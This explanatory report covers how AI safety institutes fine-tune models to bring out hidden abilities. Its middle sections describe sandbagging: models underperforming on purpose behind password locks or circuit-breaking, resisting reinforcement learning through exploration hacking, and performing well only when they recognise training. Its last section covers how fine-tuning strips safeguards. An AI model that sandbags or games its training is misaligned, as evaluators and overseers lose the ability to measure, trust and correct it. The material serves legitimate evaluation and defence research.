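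An American law would also give these powers to American evaluators. The UK institute would still depend on companies' goodwill and the US government's consent. A legal requirement for American approval before release could make "US first" a permanent rule. British negotiators would do well to ask now for a provision that lets American evaluators share models, or at least results, with allied institutes.

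## How testers train a model to bring out its full ability

In 2024, UK AISI listed five methods it used to explore what a model can do. It rewrote prompts and changed settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It also fine-tuned models, for example on question-and-answer sets from the subject under test. The other two methods were breaking a model's safeguards and building scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. The institute warned that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most a well-motivated actor could achieve.

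A later post, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, summarises a checklist for the institute's own staff. It cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power would have. The techniques it gives as examples include prompts, tools and scaffolds but not fine-tuning, though the institute may still fine-tune models.

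Neither institute appears to have published a step-by-step procedure for fine-tuning, so testers have to assemble one from general advice and ordinary machine-learning practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published the closest thing to a full procedure (METR, 2024), but it had not yet run a complete evaluation that way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

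### Setting the question and dividing the tasks

Testers should first write down what they want to learn, because the version of the model they train and the amount of data they use depend on it. To test for hidden baking knowledge, they might need a helpful-only version and a few hundred examples. To test what a customer could train the model to do with 5,000 recipes, they need the release version and all 5,000 recipes.

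Testers should also decide in advance how they will score the test and how large a gain would matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this preregistration and considers it best practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers document and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. If they skip this step, they may choose a question that suits the scores. One sign of this is a report that gives results for only three of the test's twelve topics without explaining why. The network has ten members, including the UK and the US, and its advice builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US institute released for comment.

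Testers next divide the tasks. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests two to five for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage. The network suggested this split for tuning prompts and settings. Testers who fine-tune the model need the tuning tasks for both training examples and a development set, which they use to choose between training runs. At those proportions, a final test of 100 tasks requires 333 to 500 tasks in all.

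Using the same tasks for tuning and for the final result makes a model look better than it is, and the network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It can happen by accident. If the training examples include "Why did my loaf collapse?" and the test includes "My bread sank in the oven, why?", the model has more or less been trained on the answer. Splitting the tasks at random makes such pairs likely, so it is safer to put all the tasks on one topic, or from one source, in the same set.

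According to METR, a development score well above the test score suggests that testers have fitted the model too closely to the development tasks. Comparing the scores won't reveal this if the test contains near-copies of those tasks, because they raise the test score too. Testers can check for near-copies by writing 20 new tasks after training and seeing whether the model scores as well on them.

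### Measuring the model before training

Testers need to get the best performance they can from the model before fine-tuning it, or they will credit the training with gains that a better prompt could have produced. UK AISI tells its staff to run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. Testers should also compare a few of the model's scores with those the developer published, because a faulty server set-up can weaken a model without any obvious sign.

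METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily testers could fix them. Refusals, badly formatted answers and instructions cut short by a software bug are "spurious", because a small fix would work on nearly any task. Wrong reasoning about a difficult concept is a "real" failure, which testers should try to correct on the development set but must not correct if it appears in the final test. Trade-offs fall in between, such as a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of time. Training it to work faster might improve its results on this test but worsen them on another.

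METR would do some fine-tuning even at this stage, to make the model follow instructions and use its tools properly. If testers do that, they should save the resulting model and use it as the baseline, so they can separately measure the effect of training on the subject. Testers have to read a lot of transcripts to sort failures. METR says in its *autonomy evals guide* that it hopes a small, experienced team could manage this level of elicitation within a month, but the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

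Testers can easily detect a weak baseline afterwards by adding five worked examples to the untrained model's prompt. If the examples raise its score most of the way to the trained model's, the testers hadn't prompted it well enough before.

### Choosing demonstrations and training

A demonstration is a task paired with a good answer. Experts can write the answers, but slowly. A different model can write them quickly, but it will pass on its own mistakes. Testers can also have the model they are testing attempt each task many times and keep only the correct answers. These answers contain little that the model didn't already know, which makes a later gain easier to interpret, but a model that is holding back may not produce enough of them.

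Demonstrations can also teach the model about the subject being tested. An answer that says only "Overproofed" shows the model what kind of reply the testers want. If the answer also explains how gluten weakens as dough rises, the model may learn some baking. Short answers avoid this but give the model less to imitate, so they are a poor choice when the test requires long reasoning.

Testers choose between updating every weight and training a small adapter, then set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They should compare a few settings on the development set. If the loss hardly falls, the learning rate may be too low, or a filter may have rejected part of the upload. If the loss keeps falling while the development score stalls or drops, the model is memorising the examples.

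One fine-tuning run is rarely enough, so a repeat run is worth doing even if it means trying fewer settings. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted models to answer wrongly on purpose, then fine-tuned them on a small number of correct answers. After full fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, averaged 77% on a science test over five runs, with a spread of plus or minus 32 points. A tester who did only one of those runs could have reached almost any conclusion about the model's ability.

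### Retesting and the comparison model

Testers then give the trained model the final test, with the same prompts, tools, graders and number of attempts as the untrained model had. If the untrained model had one attempt at each task and the trained one has five, some of the gain will come from the extra attempts. Testers should also check the transcripts for shortcuts and run a short test of unrelated skills. If the model can no longer do arithmetic, for example, the training was probably too harsh, and the score on the main test may also be too low.

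Testers should put a comparison model through the same training and tests. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model to check that the procedure produces a sensible score. Testers can also see how much the training data helps a model that nobody suspects of hiding its ability. The comparison model's starting score should be similar to the new model's, because a model that already solves 95% of the tasks has little room to improve, and a much weaker one may be unable to learn from the examples. An older model from the same developer is convenient but may share the new model's tendencies. An open-weight model is more independent and easier to obtain, but it may respond differently to training for reasons unrelated to the test.

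All this takes time, but without it testers may raise a false alarm. Charnock and colleagues expect longer and deeper access to reduce exaggerated findings as well as missed dangers.

### Why a gain is ambiguous

Suppose a model gets much better at diagnosing failed loaves after training. It may have known the answers all along and held them back, or the earlier prompts may have failed to bring them out. It may have learned what the grader wanted, for example one diagnosis instead of five tips. Or it may have learned about bread from the examples. A single score before and after training fits all of these. Further runs can help to separate them:

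| What the training did | Is a small training set enough? | Do examples on another subject, in the same format, help? | Does the gain reach topics missing from the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought out hidden ability | Often | Sometimes | Usually |
| Taught the answer format | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the format is the same |
| Taught new knowledge or skill | Rarely | Little | Little |

More than one of these can happen in the same run. None of the signs is conclusive, but together they can make one explanation much more likely.

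The explanation matters most when the developer will offer the model only through a chat window, because a user might find a prompt that brings out a hidden ability.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 42 of 100 test tasks. After fine-tuning, it solves 68 of the same tasks, including 30 that it failed before, but it fails 4 that it used to solve.

| | Solved after training | Failed after training | Total |
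|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before training | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Failed before training | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The first thing to check is whether chance could explain the difference, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is designed for two results on the same set of tasks. It ignores the 66 tasks where nothing changed and looks only at the 34 where something did. If training had made no difference, each of those 34 would have been as likely to change for the worse as for the better, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the result is from an even split:

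χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 4)² / (30 + 4) = 676 / 34 ≈ 19.9

Here b is the number of newly solved tasks and c the number of newly failed ones. By convention, a value above 3.84 counts as statistically significant, because chance would produce a larger value only about 5% of the time. For 34 coin tosses, the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 4, in either direction, is about 6 in a million. When fewer than about 25 tasks change, testers should use this exact calculation instead of the formula.

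The gain is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 36. That interval is calculated as if the 100 tasks were a random sample of all the tasks the testers care about. If 20 of them are variations on one puzzle, the evidence is weaker than the interval implies. The interval is also based on only one training run, and another run on the same data might have produced a different gain. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report from the US institute on making benchmark results more statistically sound.

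McNemar's test can show that the score really changed, but not why. Suppose the testers give a comparison model the same training, and it goes from 41 solved tasks to 65, with 29 newly solved and 5 newly failed. The χ² for that gain is 16.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it either. The difference between the two models' gains is only 2 points, with a rough 95% interval from −13 to 17 (treating the gains as independent). The simplest explanation is that the examples taught both models the format or the subject. The testers have found no sign that the first model was hiding any ability, but the interval is wide enough that it could have been hiding a modest amount.

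Suppose the comparison model had gone only from 41 to 44, with 9 newly solved and 6 newly failed. Its χ² is 0.6, well within chance. The first model gained 23 points more, with an interval from about 10 to 36, so something about that model made the training work. It may have been hiding the ability, or it may learn faster. The testers should next train it on 50 examples instead of 2,000. If the score still jumps to about 68, hidden ability becomes the more likely explanation.

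In either case, the report should give the scores before and after training, the number and source of the examples, and the comparison model's gain. METR also proposes that the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to prove them wrong.

### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

It is hard to test whether fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities in a frontier model, because nobody knows which of its abilities are hidden, if any. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore hid abilities themselves. They trained open-weight models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.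 The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning worked well except on the code explanations, where the trained models stayed well below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they had. When the answer was a long text, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each short answer gives the model little information.

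The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the trained models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they could with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude when it tested Claude 3, which weakens the case that those tests measured the model's full ability.

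Researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct answers and so doesn't require demonstrations. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability to write and explain code. It worked much less well on mathematics, because a model imitating a very weak mathematician rarely produces a correct answer to reward.

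Some results make it harder to tell why a score rose. In most cases, training on one subject also brought back hidden ability in others, so a gain from unrelated examples doesn't prove that the model has only learned a format. Training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, probably because any training disturbed the lock. Hidden multiple-choice ability took a few hundred examples to recover, so slow improvement doesn't prove that the model is learning something new.

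A password lock is also a simple and rather artificial way to hide an ability. In a toy experiment with very small models, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to imitate a developer deliberately protecting its model against fine-tuning.

### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the problem harder by adding circuit-breaking, training that diverts a model's internal activity, in this case whenever the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal activity while it runs. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring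 out hidden abilities, steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then tested eleven password-locked models of their own, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. A figure above 100% means that the model scored higher after fine-tuning than it did with the password, so it may also have learned a little. On a model with circuit-breaking, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, even though the password still unlocked the ability. A tester who saw such a small gain in a real model might wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

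Their own method, reference-grafting, sets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On the ordinary locks, it did about as well as fine-tuning, but it failed on circuit-breaking. It also requires some examples of honest behaviour and access to the model's internals, which a tester who can only fine-tune through a developer's servers doesn't have.

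Testers should score complete answers in any retest, even on a multiple-choice test. When Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model preferred, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. But when they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

Niyigaba and colleagues used both kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game* and got a rather different picture. The base versions in this table had no assistant training before the locking, while the instruct versions did. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and those with a ± are averages over five training runs:

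| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 28 ± 17 | 18 ± 4 | 58 ± 2 | 29 ± 11 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 39 ± 12 | 21 ± 11 | 55 ± 5 | 34 ± 11 |
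| Training a few selected components | 52 ± 1 | 52 ± 2 | 57 ± 3 | 39 ± 6 |

Simple prompts worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues devised the method in the last row, which trains only the parts of the model whose connections weaken most when it is holding back. Its results varied much less from run to run, but it requires access to the model's internals.

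These results are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery that Le and colleagues reported from fine-tuning. The locks and training set-ups differed, but the main reason may be that Niyigaba and colleagues used small numbers of demonstrations, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The safest course for a tester is to try strong prompts as well as training, use several hundred good demonstrations if the answers are short, and report the best score from any method.

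Testers can also check their training procedure before they get access to an unreleased model. METR suggests trying it on a password-locked model, which a team can make from an open-weight one. If the training fails to recover an ability that the team itself hid, then a score that doesn't rise when the developer's model is trained the same way is very weak evidence about what that model can do.

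## The UK institute's experiment with models that hide their ability

In 2025 the UK institute worked with Anthropic and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI to set up a contest testing whether skilled testers could spot models that were underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the testers lost, both before and after they were allowed to train the models. But training a model on one correct answer restored all of its hidden ability, which matters more for fine-tuning access than the testers' loss.

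### The rules

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size received the models' weights and test scores, and had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules. Anthropic had earlier run a similar game in which a blue team looked for a hidden goal. The UK institute's game added honest models as decoys, so the blue team would lose if it made false accusations.

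Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The red team made both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each a password lock like those in the previous section. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that the ability was still there. Cedar did badly on most tests, much as a smaller model would. Oak did badly only on hacking challenges, mostly by sending badly formed commands to its tools.

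The other three models were honest, but each had an odd trait. Baobab overused double negatives, as Oak did, and Maple occasionally switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was a copy of the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 300 added layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously little ability. An honest model could score no more than five points below the model it came from on any test that counted.

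To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for Cedar and Oak, and at 50% or less for each honest model. Whenever the team accused a model, the referee also had to rate the team's evidence at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The team could compare each model with the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be honest. It was not allowed to compare the five models with one another or try to work out what they were made from, because a real tester usually has only one unknown model to examine.

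In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train each model on up to sixteen demonstrations per test, written by a stronger model, Claude Opus. The limit of sixteen was meant to simulate the few examples that human experts might have time to write. The models stayed the same, and nobody told the team how it had done in the first phase.

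### One right without training, two with it

These are the probabilities of sandbagging that the blue team gave:

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team got only Oak right. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and said only Cedar should be deployed. The verdict on Oak was partly luck, since the team was more suspicious of its score on a reasoning test, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, than of its hacking score. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because it couldn't win without claiming 90% confidence.

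Oddities in the decoys caused many of the team's errors. An automated tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. The team distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, which small models tend to do anyway. It also tried sixteen system prompts, including psalms and instructions to fail, hoping that an unexpected jump in performance would expose a sandbagging model. But several honest models also improved, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

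The blue team did better when it looked inside the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise the internal activity of a model that has been told to be dishonest. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But double negatives also produced high scores, and the probes didn't work on Oak at all, so the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. In this game, access to the models' weights and internal activity was not enough without training.

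In the second phase, the team looked for a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably answered correctly and the suspect model reliably got wrong. It trained the suspect model on a single worked answer to that question up to 64 times, tested several versions saved during training and kept the best score. It used one demonstration instead of sixteen because it expected honest models to learn less from one.

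Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, and the team changed its mind about the model. The team also cleared Maple, by one percentage point. It ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges or on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and it never trained Yew. Oak had not improved at hacking after training on other tasks, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it.

An increase from one correct verdict to two is weak evidence that training helps detection. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none right 19% of the time. The same people also judged the same models twice, so some mistakes carried over from the first verdicts to the second. The scores before and after training are more informative.

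### What a single demonstration did

After the game, the researchers finished the training runs the blue team had missed. This table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved before and after training on one demonstration from the same test. An asterisk means the model was holding back at least five points on that test, judging by its score with the password. A dash means there is no score.

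| Test | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75 → 92* | 80 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 63 → 69 | 61 → 71 | 89 → 91 |
| Coding (BigCodeBench) | 44 → 53 | 53 → 59 | 53 → 55 | 57 → 57 | 40 → 40 | 39 → 47 | 48 → 50 |
| Hacking (Intercode CTF) | 31 → 59* | 28 → 64* | – | – | 18 → 25 | 21 → 25 | 57 → 63 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 37 → 54* | 49 → 54 | 55 → 65 | 49 → 54 | 26 → 35 | 30 → 36 | 50 → 55 |
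| Noughts and crosses | 59 → 100* | – | 28 → 98 | 5 → 59 | – | 97 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

On every test where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, training raised its score above the one it got with the password. Cedar, for example, scored 92% on the reasoning test after training, compared with 90% with the password. The claim that one demonstration restored the models' full performance is based on these results.

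The size of a gain doesn't reliably show how much ability a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking challenges, but the password alone raised its score by 13, from 28% to 41%. The original Llama 70B scored 57% before training and 63% after. So the red team had probably damaged Oak's hacking ability as well as locked it, and the demonstration repaired the damage, removed the lock and added a little of the improvement that an honest model would show. A tester who attributed all 36 points to sandbagging would have overstated the sandbagging almost threefold.

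The blue team struggled to use training as a detector because honest models also improved when trained. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science test, which kept the team suspicious of it. The reference model, Llama 8B, improved by 10 points on the reasoning test, which made the team doubt the method itself. The honest models' gains on noughts and crosses were very large because the computer opponent always responded the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the moves in the demonstration.

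Excluding noughts and crosses, the largest gain by an honest model is 10 points and the smallest gain on a test marked with an asterisk is 17, so a cut-off of 15 would have separated the two groups. But that choice relies on already knowing the results, which cover only two sandbagging models. To use a cut-off on a new model, testers would have to set it beforehand, from the gains of several honest models of similar ability on the same test.

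Keeping the best of several saved versions also inflates the gains somewhat. A score of about 50% on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If five saved versions were equally able and their errors independent, the best of their scores would be about 4 points too high on average. That could account for a good part of the smaller honest gains in the table. Testers can avoid this by choosing the version based on scores from separate development tasks, or by fixing the amount of training in advance.

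### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

To remove sandbagging, testers only need to get every model to perform as well as it can. It helps if training also improves an honest model that had been formatting its answers badly, because its new score is closer to what a determined user could get out of it. Detecting sandbagging is harder, because testers have to tell a sandbagging model from an honest one when training improves both.

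The password lock makes it hard to tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary on the website LessWrong, that a locked model has the same structure as an honest model that testers haven't prompted well. Both do better under some particular condition, and the difference is whether the model is holding back on purpose. Cedar and Oak may not have been doing that in any meaningful sense, since they had learned to imitate weak answers without necessarily understanding that they were underperforming. The commentary suggests that the researchers should either have trained the honest models to their full ability first or required the sandbagging ones to understand what they were doing. The first option would have made the game easier for the blue team but less realistic, because real honest models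 often have room to improve.

An institute that only has to report what a model can do may not need to know why the model's first score was low. It can train the model and report the higher score without finding out the motive. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's own summary, gives a reason to care about the motive anyway: a model that sandbags may also deceive people in other ways. A developer would want to know that before giving the model access to company computers, even if every test score was now correct.

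### Why other kinds of training failed

Testers can't always write a good demonstration for the test they care about, so it would help if training on one task removed sandbagging on all of them. This largely worked with Cedar, whose score rose by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 on noughts and crosses after training on one science question. It failed with Oak, as one reasoning demonstration raised its reasoning score by 7 points but didn't change its hacking score.

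The likely explanation is that Cedar had a broad habit of sandbagging, which any good example from a sandbagged test disrupted, while Oak sandbagged only on tasks with tools. Training Oak on a task it wasn't sandbagging gave it nothing to unlearn. A model that hid one dangerous skill but was otherwise useful would be more like Oak, so the failure with Oak is the more worrying result for government testers. Training a model on science questions can't rule out that it is hiding its hacking ability.

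Gains on tasks a model wasn't trained on also don't prove that it is sandbagging. Training the honest Llama 8B on one coding demonstration raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training it on a reasoning demonstration did.

The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of helpful answers to harmful requests, to stop them refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse and no sandbagging model recovered. Cedar and Oak were already answering the questions, but badly, so training them not to refuse didn't correct their answers. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, but often with training examples much closer to the test questions. If the result holds for other models, testers who have a helpful-only version still need to train it on the task itself.

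### How far this supports fine-tuning access

The experiment makes a good case for letting testers train a model on the tasks they are testing. The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models with full access to their weights and internals, and recommended the wrong one. Training on a single demonstration then brought out the hidden ability, which sixteen prompts had failed to do. The institute notes in its summary that access to training "is not always available to external testing organisations".

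The experiment is a weaker case for handing over the weights. The blue team had the weights, but the successful method was ordinary fine-tuning, which a developer can offer on its own servers. The service would have to let testers train many times on one example, adjust the learning rate and test versions saved during training. A commercial fine-tuning service might not allow all of these, so testers should ask about each.

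The results don't show that outsiders must do the training. Taylor and colleagues' main recommendation is that developers should train models on the test tasks before measuring dangerous abilities. An institute that accepted this would still want to choose the demonstrations and keep the test questions to itself, for the reasons given earlier about companies checking their own products.

The method may work less well on an unreleased frontier model, for several reasons. The red team trained its models to sandbag, and training may remove such a habit more easily than a strategy that a model had worked out for itself. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a reason to hold back might answer well whenever it recognised that it was in training, and keep underperforming elsewhere. Fine-tuning also recovered little from the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues tested, so even some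 artificial locks are harder to undo than the red team's.

An institute testing the most capable model in the world would also have trouble getting demonstrations, because it has no stronger model to copy from. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4 was much stronger than the models it was teaching. The institute would instead have to ask experts to write the answers or use the model's own best attempts. Even one expert answer per test could take a lot of work, since a hacking challenge can take a specialist many hours and the specialist would have to write down every command. Models that reason at length before answering also develop their own style of reasoning, and training them on someone else's reasoning could make them worse.

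All five tests also had answers that a computer could check, but many abilities that governments worry about can't be tested that way. If a tester asks for a plan to improve a laboratory procedure, there may be no perfect plan to use as a demonstration and no reliable way to score the result. Reinforcement learning would avoid the need for a demonstration, but somebody would still have to judge which answers are better.

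The main game had one blue team and two sandbagging models, both made from the same Llama model. A method that worked on only half of such models would succeed on both a quarter of the time, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the method tested from this game. The result is still better supported than two models alone would suggest, because it fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that one good demonstration is often enough when the answers are long.

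Lack of time also limited the blue team, separately from access. If the team had trained Oak on one hacking challenge, it would probably have caught Oak, and training Yew would probably have cleared Yew, making four of its five verdicts correct. But with more time it would also have seen Maple's 54-point jump at noughts and crosses, and might have accused Maple again. In a real test, the testers should prepare the training on tasks that use tools before access begins, because those runs take the longest to set up and the blue team never reached them.

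Testers might have found Oak's hidden ability without any training. The red team noted that test software that accepted badly formed commands could have closed the gap between Oak's usual score and its score with the password. The two institutes made a similar fix when they tested o1, whose tool errors apparently came from a faulty early version. Fixing the software takes less work than fine-tuning and is worth trying first.

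### Replies and later work

Readers of the LessWrong commentary mostly discussed whether Cedar and Oak were realistic. One called the models' lack of self-understanding a fundamental limitation and expected substantially different results from models that knew they were sandbagging. That knowledge could help testers, because a model might have to reason about when to fail, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. In the trial game before the main contest, the blue team caught a simpler model, rating it 91% likely to be sandbagging after finding mistakes in its code that looked deliberate. It rated a second sandbagging model at only 49% but accused no honest models, which had no odd habits to mislead it.

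The red team was also working on a model called Willow, which is more likely to regard itself as sandbagging but is harder to catch from its transcripts. It wasn't ready in time for the game, but Taylor and colleagues have since released it, so other teams can try the one-demonstration method on it. They also said they would have preferred to use several blue teams with different levels of access, rather than one team whose access changed halfway through. Separate teams would have given a fairer measure of what training adds.

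Researchers outside the institutes have since tested reinforcement learning, the obvious fallback when there are no demonstrations. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can learn to underperform so consistently that reinforcement learning has almost no good answers to reward and fails to bring out the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on correct answers restored it within about 100 training steps. For the coding tasks, those answers came from a smaller model and were filtered for quality, which is encouraging for testers who have no stronger model to supply them. These models also learned to underperform through training, so the result has the same weakness as the institute's.

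Jang and colleagues also studied frontier models but did not try to unlock them. They found that current models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about their situation, and do so more often when they find that information themselves than when a prompt supplies it. This does not show that any model has successfully resisted training.

Other evidence of sandbagging in closed models comes mainly from models told to do it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a target score. Several closed models underperformed markedly, and those better at following instructions were more prone to it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they had tried to do so spontaneously.

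Two papers from October 2026 address problems that the game left unresolved. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers tasks with no answer key, such as a security review in which a model reports the easy flaws and hides the hard ones. It assumes that testers already suspect the model and asks how to recover what it knows. *Propensities Please* uses fine-tuning to expose models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Its sandbagging test gives the model a motive by telling it that it would be modified if it scored high on a dangerous-ability test. This is closer to the feared behaviour than using a password, although the model still gets its strategy from a prompt.

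The UK institute's later work on frontier models has concentrated on the related question of whether they sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models, including the snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported using an expanded version of these tests on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The tests measure whether a model sabotages research when it has the chance, so a good result doesn't show that the model's scores on ability tests reflect its full ability. The institute has not reported whether it has tried the one-demonstration method on an unreleased closed model.

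Reading a model's reasoning may also become a less reliable alternative to training. Taylor and colleagues had hoped that real sandbagging models would reveal themselves by reasoning openly about when to fail. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in its pre-deployment tests, several of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening.

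## Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Testers can also fine-tune a model to measure how easily a customer, a thief or anyone who downloads the weights could remove its safeguards. This test matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the copies. It is much less useful for a well-guarded model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune, because attackers can only use prompts and testers would learn more from looking for jailbreaks.

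Whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the kind of safeguard. Refusal training only hides knowledge the model still has, whereas filtering the pretraining data keeps that knowledge out, so an attacker has to train the model on it. The UK institute has worked on two studies of such filtering.

### Finding the budget at which a safeguard fails

Testers first specify how many training examples an attacker can get, how much computing they can pay for and how much they know. Assumptions about skill are going out of date quickly. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the British research organisation GovAI, describes how a non-expert in biology used a coding agent to undo the data filtering of a public genome model in one weekend, without the agent ever refusing. GovAI thought the risk of misuse was probably low, because better biological models were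 already public. But testers who assume that only specialists can fine-tune a model will now underestimate the number of possible attackers.

The testers then train the model within that budget and save versions along the way, so one long run covers several computing budgets. Each amount of data needs its own run. The testers check every saved version for the harmful ability and for general ability, since an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer follow instructions.

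As with the password-locked models, testers can express the result as the share of the lost ability that the training restored:

R = (S₁ − S₀) / (S₂ − S₀)

S₀ is the protected model's score before the attack, S₁ is its score afterwards, and S₂ is the score of the same model without the safeguard. If the three scores are 30%, 65% and 80%, then R is (65 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.7.

For refusal training, a helpful-only model can supply S₂. For data filtering, the comparison requires a second model pretrained on the unfiltered data. Developers rarely have one because they would have to pay for pretraining twice. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained both models and counted performance as recovered when the filtered model matched the unfiltered one.

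Testers should report the training budget at which the safeguard failed, or a range if they only checked at intervals. If it never failed, they should report the largest budget they tried, because a safeguard that survives $1,000 of training may still fail at $2,000.

### "Deep Ignorance"

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge related to biological threats out of an open-weight language model. Seven of the ten authors worked with the UK institute and the other three at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and pretraining, and Stephen Casper of the institute led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards. The institute had a large part in the fine-tuning, but on models the team had built for the study.

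Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The filter removed documents with suspicious keywords. In one version, a small classifier then restored harmless documents in part of the data. The stricter version removed 8–9% of documents, and the models' general ability did not appear to decline.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Casper made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford press statement (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

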